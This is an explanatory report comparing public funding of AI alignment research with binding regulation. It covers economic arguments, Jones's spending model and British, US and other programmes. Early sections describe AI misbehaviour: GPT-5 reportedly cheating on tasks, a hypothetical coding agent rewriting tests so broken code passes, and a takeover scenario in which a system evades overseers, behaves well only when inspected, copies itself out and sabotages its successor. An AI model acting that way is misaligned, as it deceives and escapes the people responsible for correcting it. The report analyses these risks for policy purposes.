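# Government funding for AI alignment research: what it can and cannot achieve compared with regulation

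## Alignment research, public money and binding rules

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on checking whether they do. Several governments, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, now help fund it. Much of the concern behind this funding is about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Governments can also use the law to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, to test those systems, open them to inspection, or hold off building some of them. People who agree that the danger is serious still disagree about how far research funding can reduce it and how much only law can do.

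### What misalignment is

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is monitoring it. A misaligned system does something else, possibly very competently.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found a mild case in 2025 when it examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out as it worked, and caught the model cheating many times, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

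A hypothetical example shows how this kind of cheating can arise. A company asks a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long computer tasks independently, to repair a program until it passes all its automatic tests. The agent can repair the program, or it can rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. If the developer trained the agent by rewarding passed tests, both methods earned the same reward, and tampering is easier to stumble on when the problem is hard. The developer did not intend to encourage tampering, but it rewarded passed tests, which are an imperfect measure of whether a program works.

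When a model rewrites a test, someone loses an afternoon. People fear catastrophe because the same mechanism could operate in a much more capable system with access to much more. Suppose a developer lets such a system run its experiments, gives it access to the company's computers and to the code that will train its successor, and rewards it for measured results. Human overseers sometimes get in the way of those results by stopping runs and withdrawing permissions, so training could favour behaviour that gets round them, much as it favoured tampering with the tests. A system that behaved well only under inspection would pass its release tests. It might then copy itself to computers outside the company or plant flaws in its successor, and at some level of ability people could no longer undo the damage.

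That is a chain of suppositions, and sceptics dispute most of it. Nobody has observed a system go through the whole sequence, and METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming to hide its abilities. There is more evidence for the early steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, cites small-scale experiments with signs that advanced AI could act in ways that undermine its intended objectives, and a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face raised the question outside the laboratory. Ordinary quality control does not settle the matter because, as Singh (2026) notes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain.

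How soon any of this could matter depends on what AI systems can do. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, by the company's own estimate in *Research acceleration* (2026). METR's best guess is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Performance is much weaker where success is hard to check. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real work inside Google and OpenAI, the models reach 80 percent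 success only on tasks of about 9 to 16 minutes.

### What counts as alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the work into preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. For the coding agent above, prevention might mean locking the test files and having a separate program check every edit. Design might mean changing the training so that tampering earns no reward, or learning to read the agent's internal computations well enough to see what it is working towards.

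Capability research makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. It overlaps with alignment research. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully reduces one kind of misalignment and also makes the model a better product. A government grant for such a method may therefore pay for work a company would have done anyway, or speed up the development that worried the government in the first place.

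Research on misuse deals with a different failure, in which the system obeys a user who wants to attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, ties misuse to developers' safeguards and how they test them. He ties loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The two kinds of research share some methods. But a model that serves its user perfectly would also help a user who wants to kill people, so even complete success in alignment would leave part of the catastrophic risk unchanged.

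### Public funding, binding rules and voluntary commitments

Public funding comes in several forms. Grants pay researchers before anyone knows the result. The UK institute's Alignment Project, for example, offers up to £1 million per project and sometimes more. Government laboratories employ researchers whose salaries do not depend on a developer. Free computing power helps university groups that cannot afford experiments on large models. Prizes pay only for success, but the sponsor has to define success in advance, which for alignment is itself an unsolved research problem. All of these forms of funding give developers more methods to choose from, but none requires developers to use them.

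A binding rule does. It is a legal duty on developers that carries a penalty for breach, and a few jurisdictions already have some. The outline that Amodei published in November 2026 gives an idea of the range. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its contents:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
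- independent safety tests, with government power to block a model that fails;
- outside evaluators who work within the company with access like an employee's;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor;
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further.

Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw any AI too powerful for humans to control. Liability, by contrast, makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, so it lowers risk only as far as the prospect of paying changes what the developer does beforehand.

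Voluntary commitments are an option between public funding and regulation. A developer makes a public promise that no authority can enforce. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while the company voluntarily adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. These delays are a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but Anthropic set the length of the wait itself, can drop it, and cannot impose it on anyone else.

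Voluntary access to evidence has similar limits. Anthropic let METR spend 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its broad conclusions about risk, but outsiders must largely take them on trust. OpenAI, which voluntarily publishes its own measurements of research speed, argues that the law should require such reporting from every laboratory.

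### The two positions

The case for public research money is that nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable system and show that it is aligned. The UK AI Security Institute considers today's methods for training and controlling AI likely insufficient for future systems. A law cannot make developers use a method that does not exist, and a regulator with the power to block dangerous models needs some way to identify them. Even a complete halt to development would only delay the problem, and researchers would still have to solve it. A method published in London can also work in California or Beijing without a treaty. On this view, public money addresses the source of the danger, and rules written before the science exists will either fail to address it or forbid the wrong things.

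The case for binding rules starts from the fact that research obliges nobody to do anything. Developers decide how fast to build and when to release, and any developer that slows down alone falls behind the others. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that this competition could make safety harder to prioritise. Faster development adds to the problem. Rodriguez points out that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, every round leaves less time to check that the new model is safe before it is used in development. Under these conditions, only developers who want a better alignment method and can spare the time will adopt it, and they may respond to the added safety by going faster. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require regulating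 the development process itself.

Many people hold parts of both views. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he has become convinced that investing in risk prevention is not enough unless capabilities also advance more slowly, so that prevention can keep up. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He runs one of the companies that a slowdown would bind, so he knows the work from inside but also has a commercial interest in the rules.

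Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is and how long a delay in AI development is politically realistic. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, an essay on an online forum, very roughly quantifies the trade-off using spending figures from 2024. It assumes that doubling the time available doubles progress, but that doubling the number of researchers increases progress by much less. A delay that doubled the time available would also let more people train as researchers, and on these assumptions it would do as much for alignment as an eightfold rise in spending, from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion a year. That favours regulation, but the essay estimates that such a delay could cost the big technology companies $5,000 billion in expected value, and those companies are fighting regulation. By comparison, the extra research money would be about 0.2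 percent of the American military budget.

The politics have shifted since 2024, though perhaps not enough to change that comparison. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes needed to get through the Senate elected in November 2026. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives.

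### From money to lower risk

For public research money to lower catastrophic risk, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The money funds additional work, meaning research that nobody would otherwise have done.
2. The work yields a usable method in time, before developers build the systems that need it.
3. Developers adopt the method, even where it costs them speed or performance.
4. Total risk falls after competitors react. If a safer method leads companies to release sooner or take bolder steps, some of the gain disappears.

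Each link counts only if the earlier ones held, so their probabilities and shares multiply. The figures below are invented for illustration. In this example, none of the programme's research would have happened without public funding, and its method halves the risk from any developer who uses it.

| Step | Invented figure | Share of total risk removed so far |
|---|---|---|
| The method halves risk where developers use it | 50% | 50% |
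| It arrives in time | 30% | 15% |
| Developers behind this share of the risk adopt it | 60% | 9% |
| This share of the gain survives racing | 70% | 6.3% |

A method that sounded like half a solution reduces the risk by about 6 percent on average. This reduction is relative, so a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would fall to about 9.4 percent. The average combines a 70 percent chance that the method comes too late and the programme achieves nothing with a 30 percent chance that the risk falls by 21 percent.

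The calculation is most useful for seeing how a change in one link would affect the result. If half of the funded research would have happened anyway, the 6 percent falls to roughly 3 percent. If every developer adopted the method, the figure would rise to 10.5 percent without further research. The last link can be negative if competitors respond to a safety gain by taking on more risk than the method removed.

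A binding rule affects several factors in the same calculation. A duty to use the method could push adoption towards 100 percent. A limit that applies to every competing developer at once could give the research more time and reduce how much of the gain is lost in the race. If, again using invented figures, the research has a 45 percent chance of arriving in time, adoption is 100 percent and 90 percent of the gain survives the race, the same method removes about 20 percent of the risk.

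Regulation can fail too, because legislators may not pass it, regulators may not notice breaches, and the limits may not apply to what creates the danger. Restrictions on data centres in some American states may have this last problem. The Center for AI Safety expects companies to build in other states instead, and engineers can keep making models more capable through better algorithms without new data centres.

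## Why companies underinvest in alignment and how much public money that could justify

A research grant adds nothing if a company would have paid for the same work. Economic theory gives several reasons to expect companies to underfund alignment research. Rivals can use the findings, most of the cost comes before any benefit, and a developer bears only part of the harm it risks causing. Grants can compensate for the first two problems, but they do much less about harm to other people.

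### Findings that rivals can use

Suppose a method for detecting hidden goals in an AI system costs $100 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $200 million, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that pays for it alone loses $60 million, while the other four get the method for free once a researcher publishes it or changes employer. Each developer is therefore better off waiting for another to pay. If a government spends the $100 million and publishes the method, all five can use it.

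Economists call a benefit that goes to people who did not pay for it a spillover, and spillovers are the usual argument for public research grants. Trout (2025) applies this argument to AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Alignment research consists mostly of ideas, which spill over more easily than machinery does. Much of the cost is also fixed, because a developer pays the same for a method whether it has one million customers or a hundred million. When more competitors divide the market, each has fewer sales to spread that cost over, so stronger competition can mean less research. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, favours compulsory insurance as another way to pool money for research.

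In most industries, companies protect their findings with patents or secrecy, which restores the reward for research by keeping rivals from using the results. Protecting alignment research this way defeats much of its purpose, because a developer without the method could still build a system that causes a catastrophe.

Governments have a milder version of the same problem. A country that pays for alignment research gets only part of the benefit, since a good method protects people everywhere. Governments acting separately will therefore tend to spend too little as well.

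The evidence that companies underinvest in alignment comes from theory and from other industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites studies of markets where fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little, and a product gains value as more people use it. These studies find that firms tend to spend too little on safety when competition is fierce. But the report says that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking.

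### Harm that falls on other people

Developers give away benefits through spillovers, but they also impose dangers on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calls the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on everyone else a hazard externality.

Another invented example shows why a grant does not remove a company's incentive to release a model early. Suppose that releasing a month early earns the company an extra $100 million and adds $1 billion of expected harm, of which $50 million falls on the company itself. The company comes out $50 million ahead, so it releases early. Now suppose that a government-funded method halves the danger and costs nothing to use. The expected harm falls to $500 million, but the company's share falls to $25 million, so its gain from releasing early rises to $75 million. A legal limit on releases would change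 its decision, as would a charge equal to the harm.

Courts could in principle impose such a charge afterwards by awarding damages. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and Trout notes that this limit matters most for large catastrophes. Once the possible damage exceeds the company's assets, the company would pay no more for a catastrophe ten times worse.

The hazard externality also reduces private spending on alignment research, because a developer that makes its systems safer gets only a fraction of the benefit. A grant can fund the missing research, but it doesn't change developers' decisions about speed and release.

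Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much those decisions could matter. Three developers race through a period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. If every developer has to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance falls to 53.6 percent. If they all move at the pace that is best for them as a group, it falls to 4.1 percent. These figures are illustrative, and the 75 percent comes from another group's scenario. Gan also assumes that half of ordinary safety learning takes time but no dedicated computing power, which makes slowing down look especially valuable.

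### What companies would pay for anyway

Developers do spend money on safety, and one objection to public funding is that they already have good reason to, because unsafe products sell badly. A company whose coding agent deletes its customers' files, for example, will soon lose customers. On this view, most grants have low additionality, the economists' term for the share of funded research that would not have happened without the funding.

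*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how far the profit motive leads companies to invest in safety. It considers a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency loses money when the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training, and they bargain over what the agencies pay for access. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may invest too little, because the bargaining leaves the agencies with part of the gain from a safer model.

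This supports the objection for everyday faults, but even for those faults, the shortfall appears in the part of the market that frontier developers occupy. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks.

Trout similarly distinguishes faults that customers notice from rare disasters. Language models often present invented claims as fact, and a company that solved this problem would have a substantial advantage over its competitors. Companies have also worked hard to refine the standard technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Governments have little reason to fund more of either kind of work. But customers cannot tell whether a model has a small chance of causing a disaster, and they will not pay much more for a model that is less likely to cause one. Work on systems that do not exist yet also pays off late, if at all, while many AI companies need to grow fast to keep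 their investors.

The evidence that companies neglect this kind of work is suggestive. Trout points to press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman systems. OpenAI had pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to that problem over four years. In a survey of machine learning experts that Trout cites, 70 percent thought safety research should have more or much more priority. But a company can disband a team and continue the team's work elsewhere, and the experts may also favour more research on many other subjects.

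How much research a grant adds beyond what would have happened without it is likely to vary widely between projects. A grant to make chatbots follow instructions more faithfully should add little. Funding a test that reveals flaws in all developers' models should add more, since a company that paid for the test would be helping its rivals and might embarrass itself. Grants may add the most when they fund designs that would replace today's methods, such as systems with mathematically proven safety guarantees. Trout doubts that even insurers would fund entirely new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they insure.

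It is less clear whether interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, needs public money. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 analysis published on an online forum, finds that the subject gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This is probably because companies pay for much of the research themselves, and a count of grants would miss that money. A new grant might therefore duplicate the companies' work, but it might also let outsiders study questions that the companies would rather not publish on.

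A grant can displace other money too. If a foundation would have funded the same project, it can fund its next choice instead, so the public still gains something from the grant, but less than the project's full value. If the grant hires someone who would have done similar research at a company, it changes only where the work is done.

### Jones's calculation

How much it would be worth spending in total is a separate question. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, offers the best-known answer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with a short sum:

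1. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules.
2. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person.
3. The United States produces about $85,000 a person each year, so $100,000 is more than a year of GDP.
4. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a person each year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP.

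This counts only Americans alive now. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If a programme removes a tenth of it, the programme is worth $10,000 a person. Jones therefore builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and lowering the risk, and in which some of the risk remains however much they spend. With total spending measured in years of GDP, the formula can be written as

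remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^x]

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, ξ is the fraction of the removable share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and x is the amount spent, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, Jones assumes that δ is 1 percent and that φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent.

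Jones calculates that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending in Jones's model, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20 percent of the risk | 5.9% |
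| A year's GDP eliminates 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the right inputs for the model, Jones also ran it 10 million times with randomly drawn values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, so he concludes that spending at least that much can be justified in most scenarios. In 33 percent of the runs, optimal spending was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

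### How much the result depends on effectiveness

Jones assumes, rather than measures, how well spending works. In the random runs, spending a year's GDP can eliminate anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the removable risk. The 65 percent therefore describes the range of assumptions, and is not a 65 percent chance that the spending would be worthwhile. Jones acknowledges this gap in his August 2025 slides, which follow the short calculation with the words "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

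Jones's model also appears to reach 15.8 percent by counting the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. In the main case, spending a year's GDP costs about $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend should be zero. If the model does count this way, the percentages in the table are much too high on Jones's own assumptions, and far fewer scenarios would justify spending 1 percent of GDP.

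Spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is larger or the research more effective. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a 5 percent risk and the other assumptions unchanged, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by 1.25 percentage points. That reduction is worth $125,000 a person, more than the $85,000 it would cost.

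For sums a government might spend, it is easier to ask how much a programme would have to reduce the risk of everyone dying to be worth its cost. The slides suggest that about $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, is easy to justify. Ten years at that rate would cost about $3,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If each life is valued at $10 million, the programme would pay for itself by cutting a 1 percent risk to 0.97 percent. A $1 billion programme would need to lower the risk by only about 3 in 10 million.

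That is a low bar, although nobody can measure whether a programme clears it. Jones's formula is not much help for a field this small, because it treats the first billion dollars as hardly more productive than the thousandth billion. Early money might achieve far more than the formula implies if good projects lack funding, or almost nothing if there are too few people to do the work.

### Paying for research or paying for delay

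The calculation applies to any way of reducing the risk, not just research. The Covid-19 comparison concerns activity that people gave up, and Jones's slides list slowing AI development among the possible ways to reduce the risk. If Americans should be willing to pay $100,000 each in taxes to remove a 1 percent risk, they should also be willing to accept an equivalent loss from delayed products.

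The same test applies to regulation. The forum essay that compared research funding with regulation estimated that a long delay would cost the big technology companies $5 trillion. That is about $15,000 for each American, so to be worth it the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.15 percentage points, five times the reduction needed to justify the trillion-dollar research programme. The estimate leaves out what customers would lose while they waited for better AI, and any benefit to people outside the United States. A high enough value on life can justify either policy, so the choice between them depends on how much risk each removes for its cost.

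In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares two ways a developer can find more computing power for safety. It can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer. Under Gan's main assumptions, taking it from capability research sacrifices less once that research uses more than about 64 percent of the developer's computing power. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. By this test, the developer could do more safety work with less harm to its customers by slowing its capability research. A rule could move computing power within a company, but a grant to outside researchers cannot.

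Jones also raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run their models, and spending the revenue on safety research. This would help with both failures, because the revenue would pay for findings that developers share and the tax would make speed more expensive. The tax would still be weaker than a limit, because a developer that expects to win a very large market may choose to pay it.

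### The one-third proposal and current spending

The best-known spending target comes from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and their colleagues (2023). In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, they call on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argue that the stakes call for safety spending comparable to spending on capabilities, when only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They did not derive the target from a calculation like Jones's, and they do not explain why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half.

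The target covers much more than alignment research, including defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, ways to reduce bias, and tests for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. They also say that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and they ask for binding rules alongside the funding.

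It is hard to tell how far companies are from devoting a third of their research to safety, because they do not publish comparable figures and can easily label work that improves their products as safety research. Gan's models assume that a developer uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety. If those shares were accurate, safety would have to rise to about 18 percent of all computing power to make up a third of research.

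Outside the AI companies, spending on safety is small by the industry's standards. *The State of AI 2025* (Air Street Press, 2025), which an investment firm publishes, puts the 2025 spending of 11 major American safety organisations at $133 million, less than the leading AI companies spend in a day.

Philanthropic funding has grown quickly since then. According to the July 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the largest donor in the field, Coefficient Giving, is more than doubling its grants this year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reported that the total it had directed to reducing AI risks rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The foundation Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion across all its causes, but its AI work includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.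 It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its resources depend on an AI developer's success.

These amounts suggest that philanthropists will spend at least several hundred million dollars on AI safety in 2026. Many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses, some grants may appear twice, and much of the money goes to policy work, training and other activities besides alignment research. Investors have put about $268 million more into safety startups, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Because investors expect a return, their money is likely to go to products that customers will buy, where the case for public funding is weakest.

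Even $2 billion a year from all these sources would be 2 percent of the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), he said that he could not name the right amount but that it was far above current spending. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Donors now give much more, so that lead may not have lasted.

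## What governments have funded so far

Governments pay for alignment research through a few programmes, most of them small. The best known is Britain's Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs for a coalition of governments, companies and donors. Within about a year of the project's launch, the institute had received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects. It had also announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

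### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services added up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered money to startups working on alignment. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to about £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

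The £27 million comes from both public and private funders. The public funders include UK AISI, two British research funding bodies, and institutes in Canada and Australia. The rest comes from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic and investment funds. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million that the fund gained in February. The announcements don't include a full breakdown, but subtracting OpenAI's share leaves at most about £21 million from governments.

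The fund received far more applications than it could pay for. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and UK AISI shortlisted 101 of them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one applicant in 13 received a grant. After reading the applications, Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, had counted about 100 very promising proposals, estimated that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short, and appealed for more donors. The fund later received another £12 million, just below the low end of his estimate. This suggests that some good proposals went unfunded for lack of money, although Irving was trying to raise money when he made the estimate.

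UK AISI chose the projects in two stages. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. Shortlisted applicants then spent about a month improving their plans with one of the institute's researchers. That researcher had no say in the final decision, which followed a review by a separate panel. UK AISI's *How to apply* says that each funder could also score the applications by its own criteria.

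None of the five criteria directly covers whether the research would have happened without the grant, although applicants had to explain why they needed the money. But the institute's Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI safety and security, asks for research that would not otherwise occur, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Applicants have an obvious reason to say they meet this condition, but reviewers at least have to consider whether they do.

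### What the grants pay for

Three of the 60 projects show the range. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it.

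The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on incentives. Economists have long studied how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. Some of that theory may carry over to AI systems, but they will also require new theory. For example, the project examines how to use a developer's ability to make an AI system forget something, which an employer cannot do with an employee.

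At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. The team will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, which would help capability research as well. Companies have more reason to pay for a better optimiser than for the economists' theory, so the Stanford grant is more likely to duplicate private research.

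It is too early to judge the results. UK AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so a team that started in early 2026 could still be working in 2028. The grant terms should help any new method spread. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AISI, 2025) explains that researchers own what they invent, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. This makes it hard for a company to use a patent to keep such a method from its rivals.

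### The second round

In February 2026, the government said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

The notice gives no reason. The loss of staff is a more plausible explanation than a lack of good applicants, since 41 shortlisted teams had just missed out. In June, Irving and two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped launch a nonprofit called Resolution. More of the team, which had run the Alignment Project, planned to follow. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute. The timing of the departures fits the change of plan, but a shortage of money or a decision to try a different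 kind of grant might also explain it.

The institute is still worried about the limits of current methods. In November 2026, it told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that these methods would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

The government is still funding AI safety. In October, it promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the institute's annual budget, which Mint's *AI oversight* puts at about £66 million. But the institute also tests models and studies cyberattacks and other misuse, and the announcement does not specify how much of the new money will go to alignment. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by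 a trade association for technology companies, puts the government's total package for AI security at more than £415 million. The other large items are for biosecurity and defence against cyberattacks, which mainly concern misuse.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI and programmes in other countries

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme aimed to replace tests, which can miss failures, with mathematical proof.

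To run an electricity grid under the original plan, for example, experts would first write a mathematical model of the grid and state precisely what must never happen, such as an overloaded power line. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid and supply a proof that, in the model, no line will overload. A much simpler program would check the proof. Because the checker would reject a false proof, the operators would have to trust the model of the grid but not the AI system. Writing such a model is hard even for one well-understood network, and nobody knows how to do it for everything that a general-purpose AI system might affect.

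ARIA changed the course of its Safeguarded AI programme from November 2025, dropping parts of the original plan, and set out a new thesis in May 2026. ARIA also helps fund the Alignment Project. At that project's launch, Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, expressed particular interest in mathematical work that would complement Safeguarded AI.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, began its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. The programme offered up to $20 million, part of it from the donor now called Coefficient Giving. Researchers had to look for ways to show that a machine-learning system would stay safe even in conditions its designers had not foreseen. Such systems include self-driving cars as well as language models, so only some of the work bears on catastrophic risk. NSF has since archived the programme.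 In 2026, NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out a plan for a new programme called AI Forge.

The American counterpart of UK AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States spends less even though most of the leading developers are based there and Britain has no major developer of its own.

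Canada and Australia have set up their own safety institutes and also joined the British fund. In the first round, the Canadian institute's research programme paid for projects by four Canadian researchers, two of whom work with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2026). Joining the fund lets a smaller country support its own researchers without building a complete selection process. It also makes governments less likely to wait for each other to pay, since each can see what its partners contribute.

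Elsewhere, governments usually fund alignment as a small part of broader work. The European Union funds research on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. Japan's safety institute works largely on evaluation and standards, and China's National Natural Science Foundation has included the alignment of large models among its grant topics. Spending on alignment is difficult to separate from the rest of these budgets.

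### Resolution and the difference in scale

In July 2026, the private donor Coefficient Giving promised up to $160 million to Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving leads, only weeks after its launch, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes it as the donor's largest AI safety grant ever. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* states that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

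Resolution is looking for two kinds of reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. One is a scientific understanding of how training shapes a model. The other is a proof that, under stated assumptions, enough training with a given method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. The founders hope to bring practice close enough to those assumptions for the proofs to be informative, though they do not expect to prove this for real neural networks. They are pursuing several lines of research because they know of none that is very likely to succeed alone, and they acknowledge that every one could fail.

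The table compares the main public programmes with two private commitments.

| Programme | Who pays | Amount | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK AISI, other public bodies, companies and donors | about £27 million | Similar round unlikely in 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million | New thesis in May |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and a philanthropic partner | up to $20 million | Archived |
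| Additional money for UK AISI | British government | £120 million for all its work | Announced in October |
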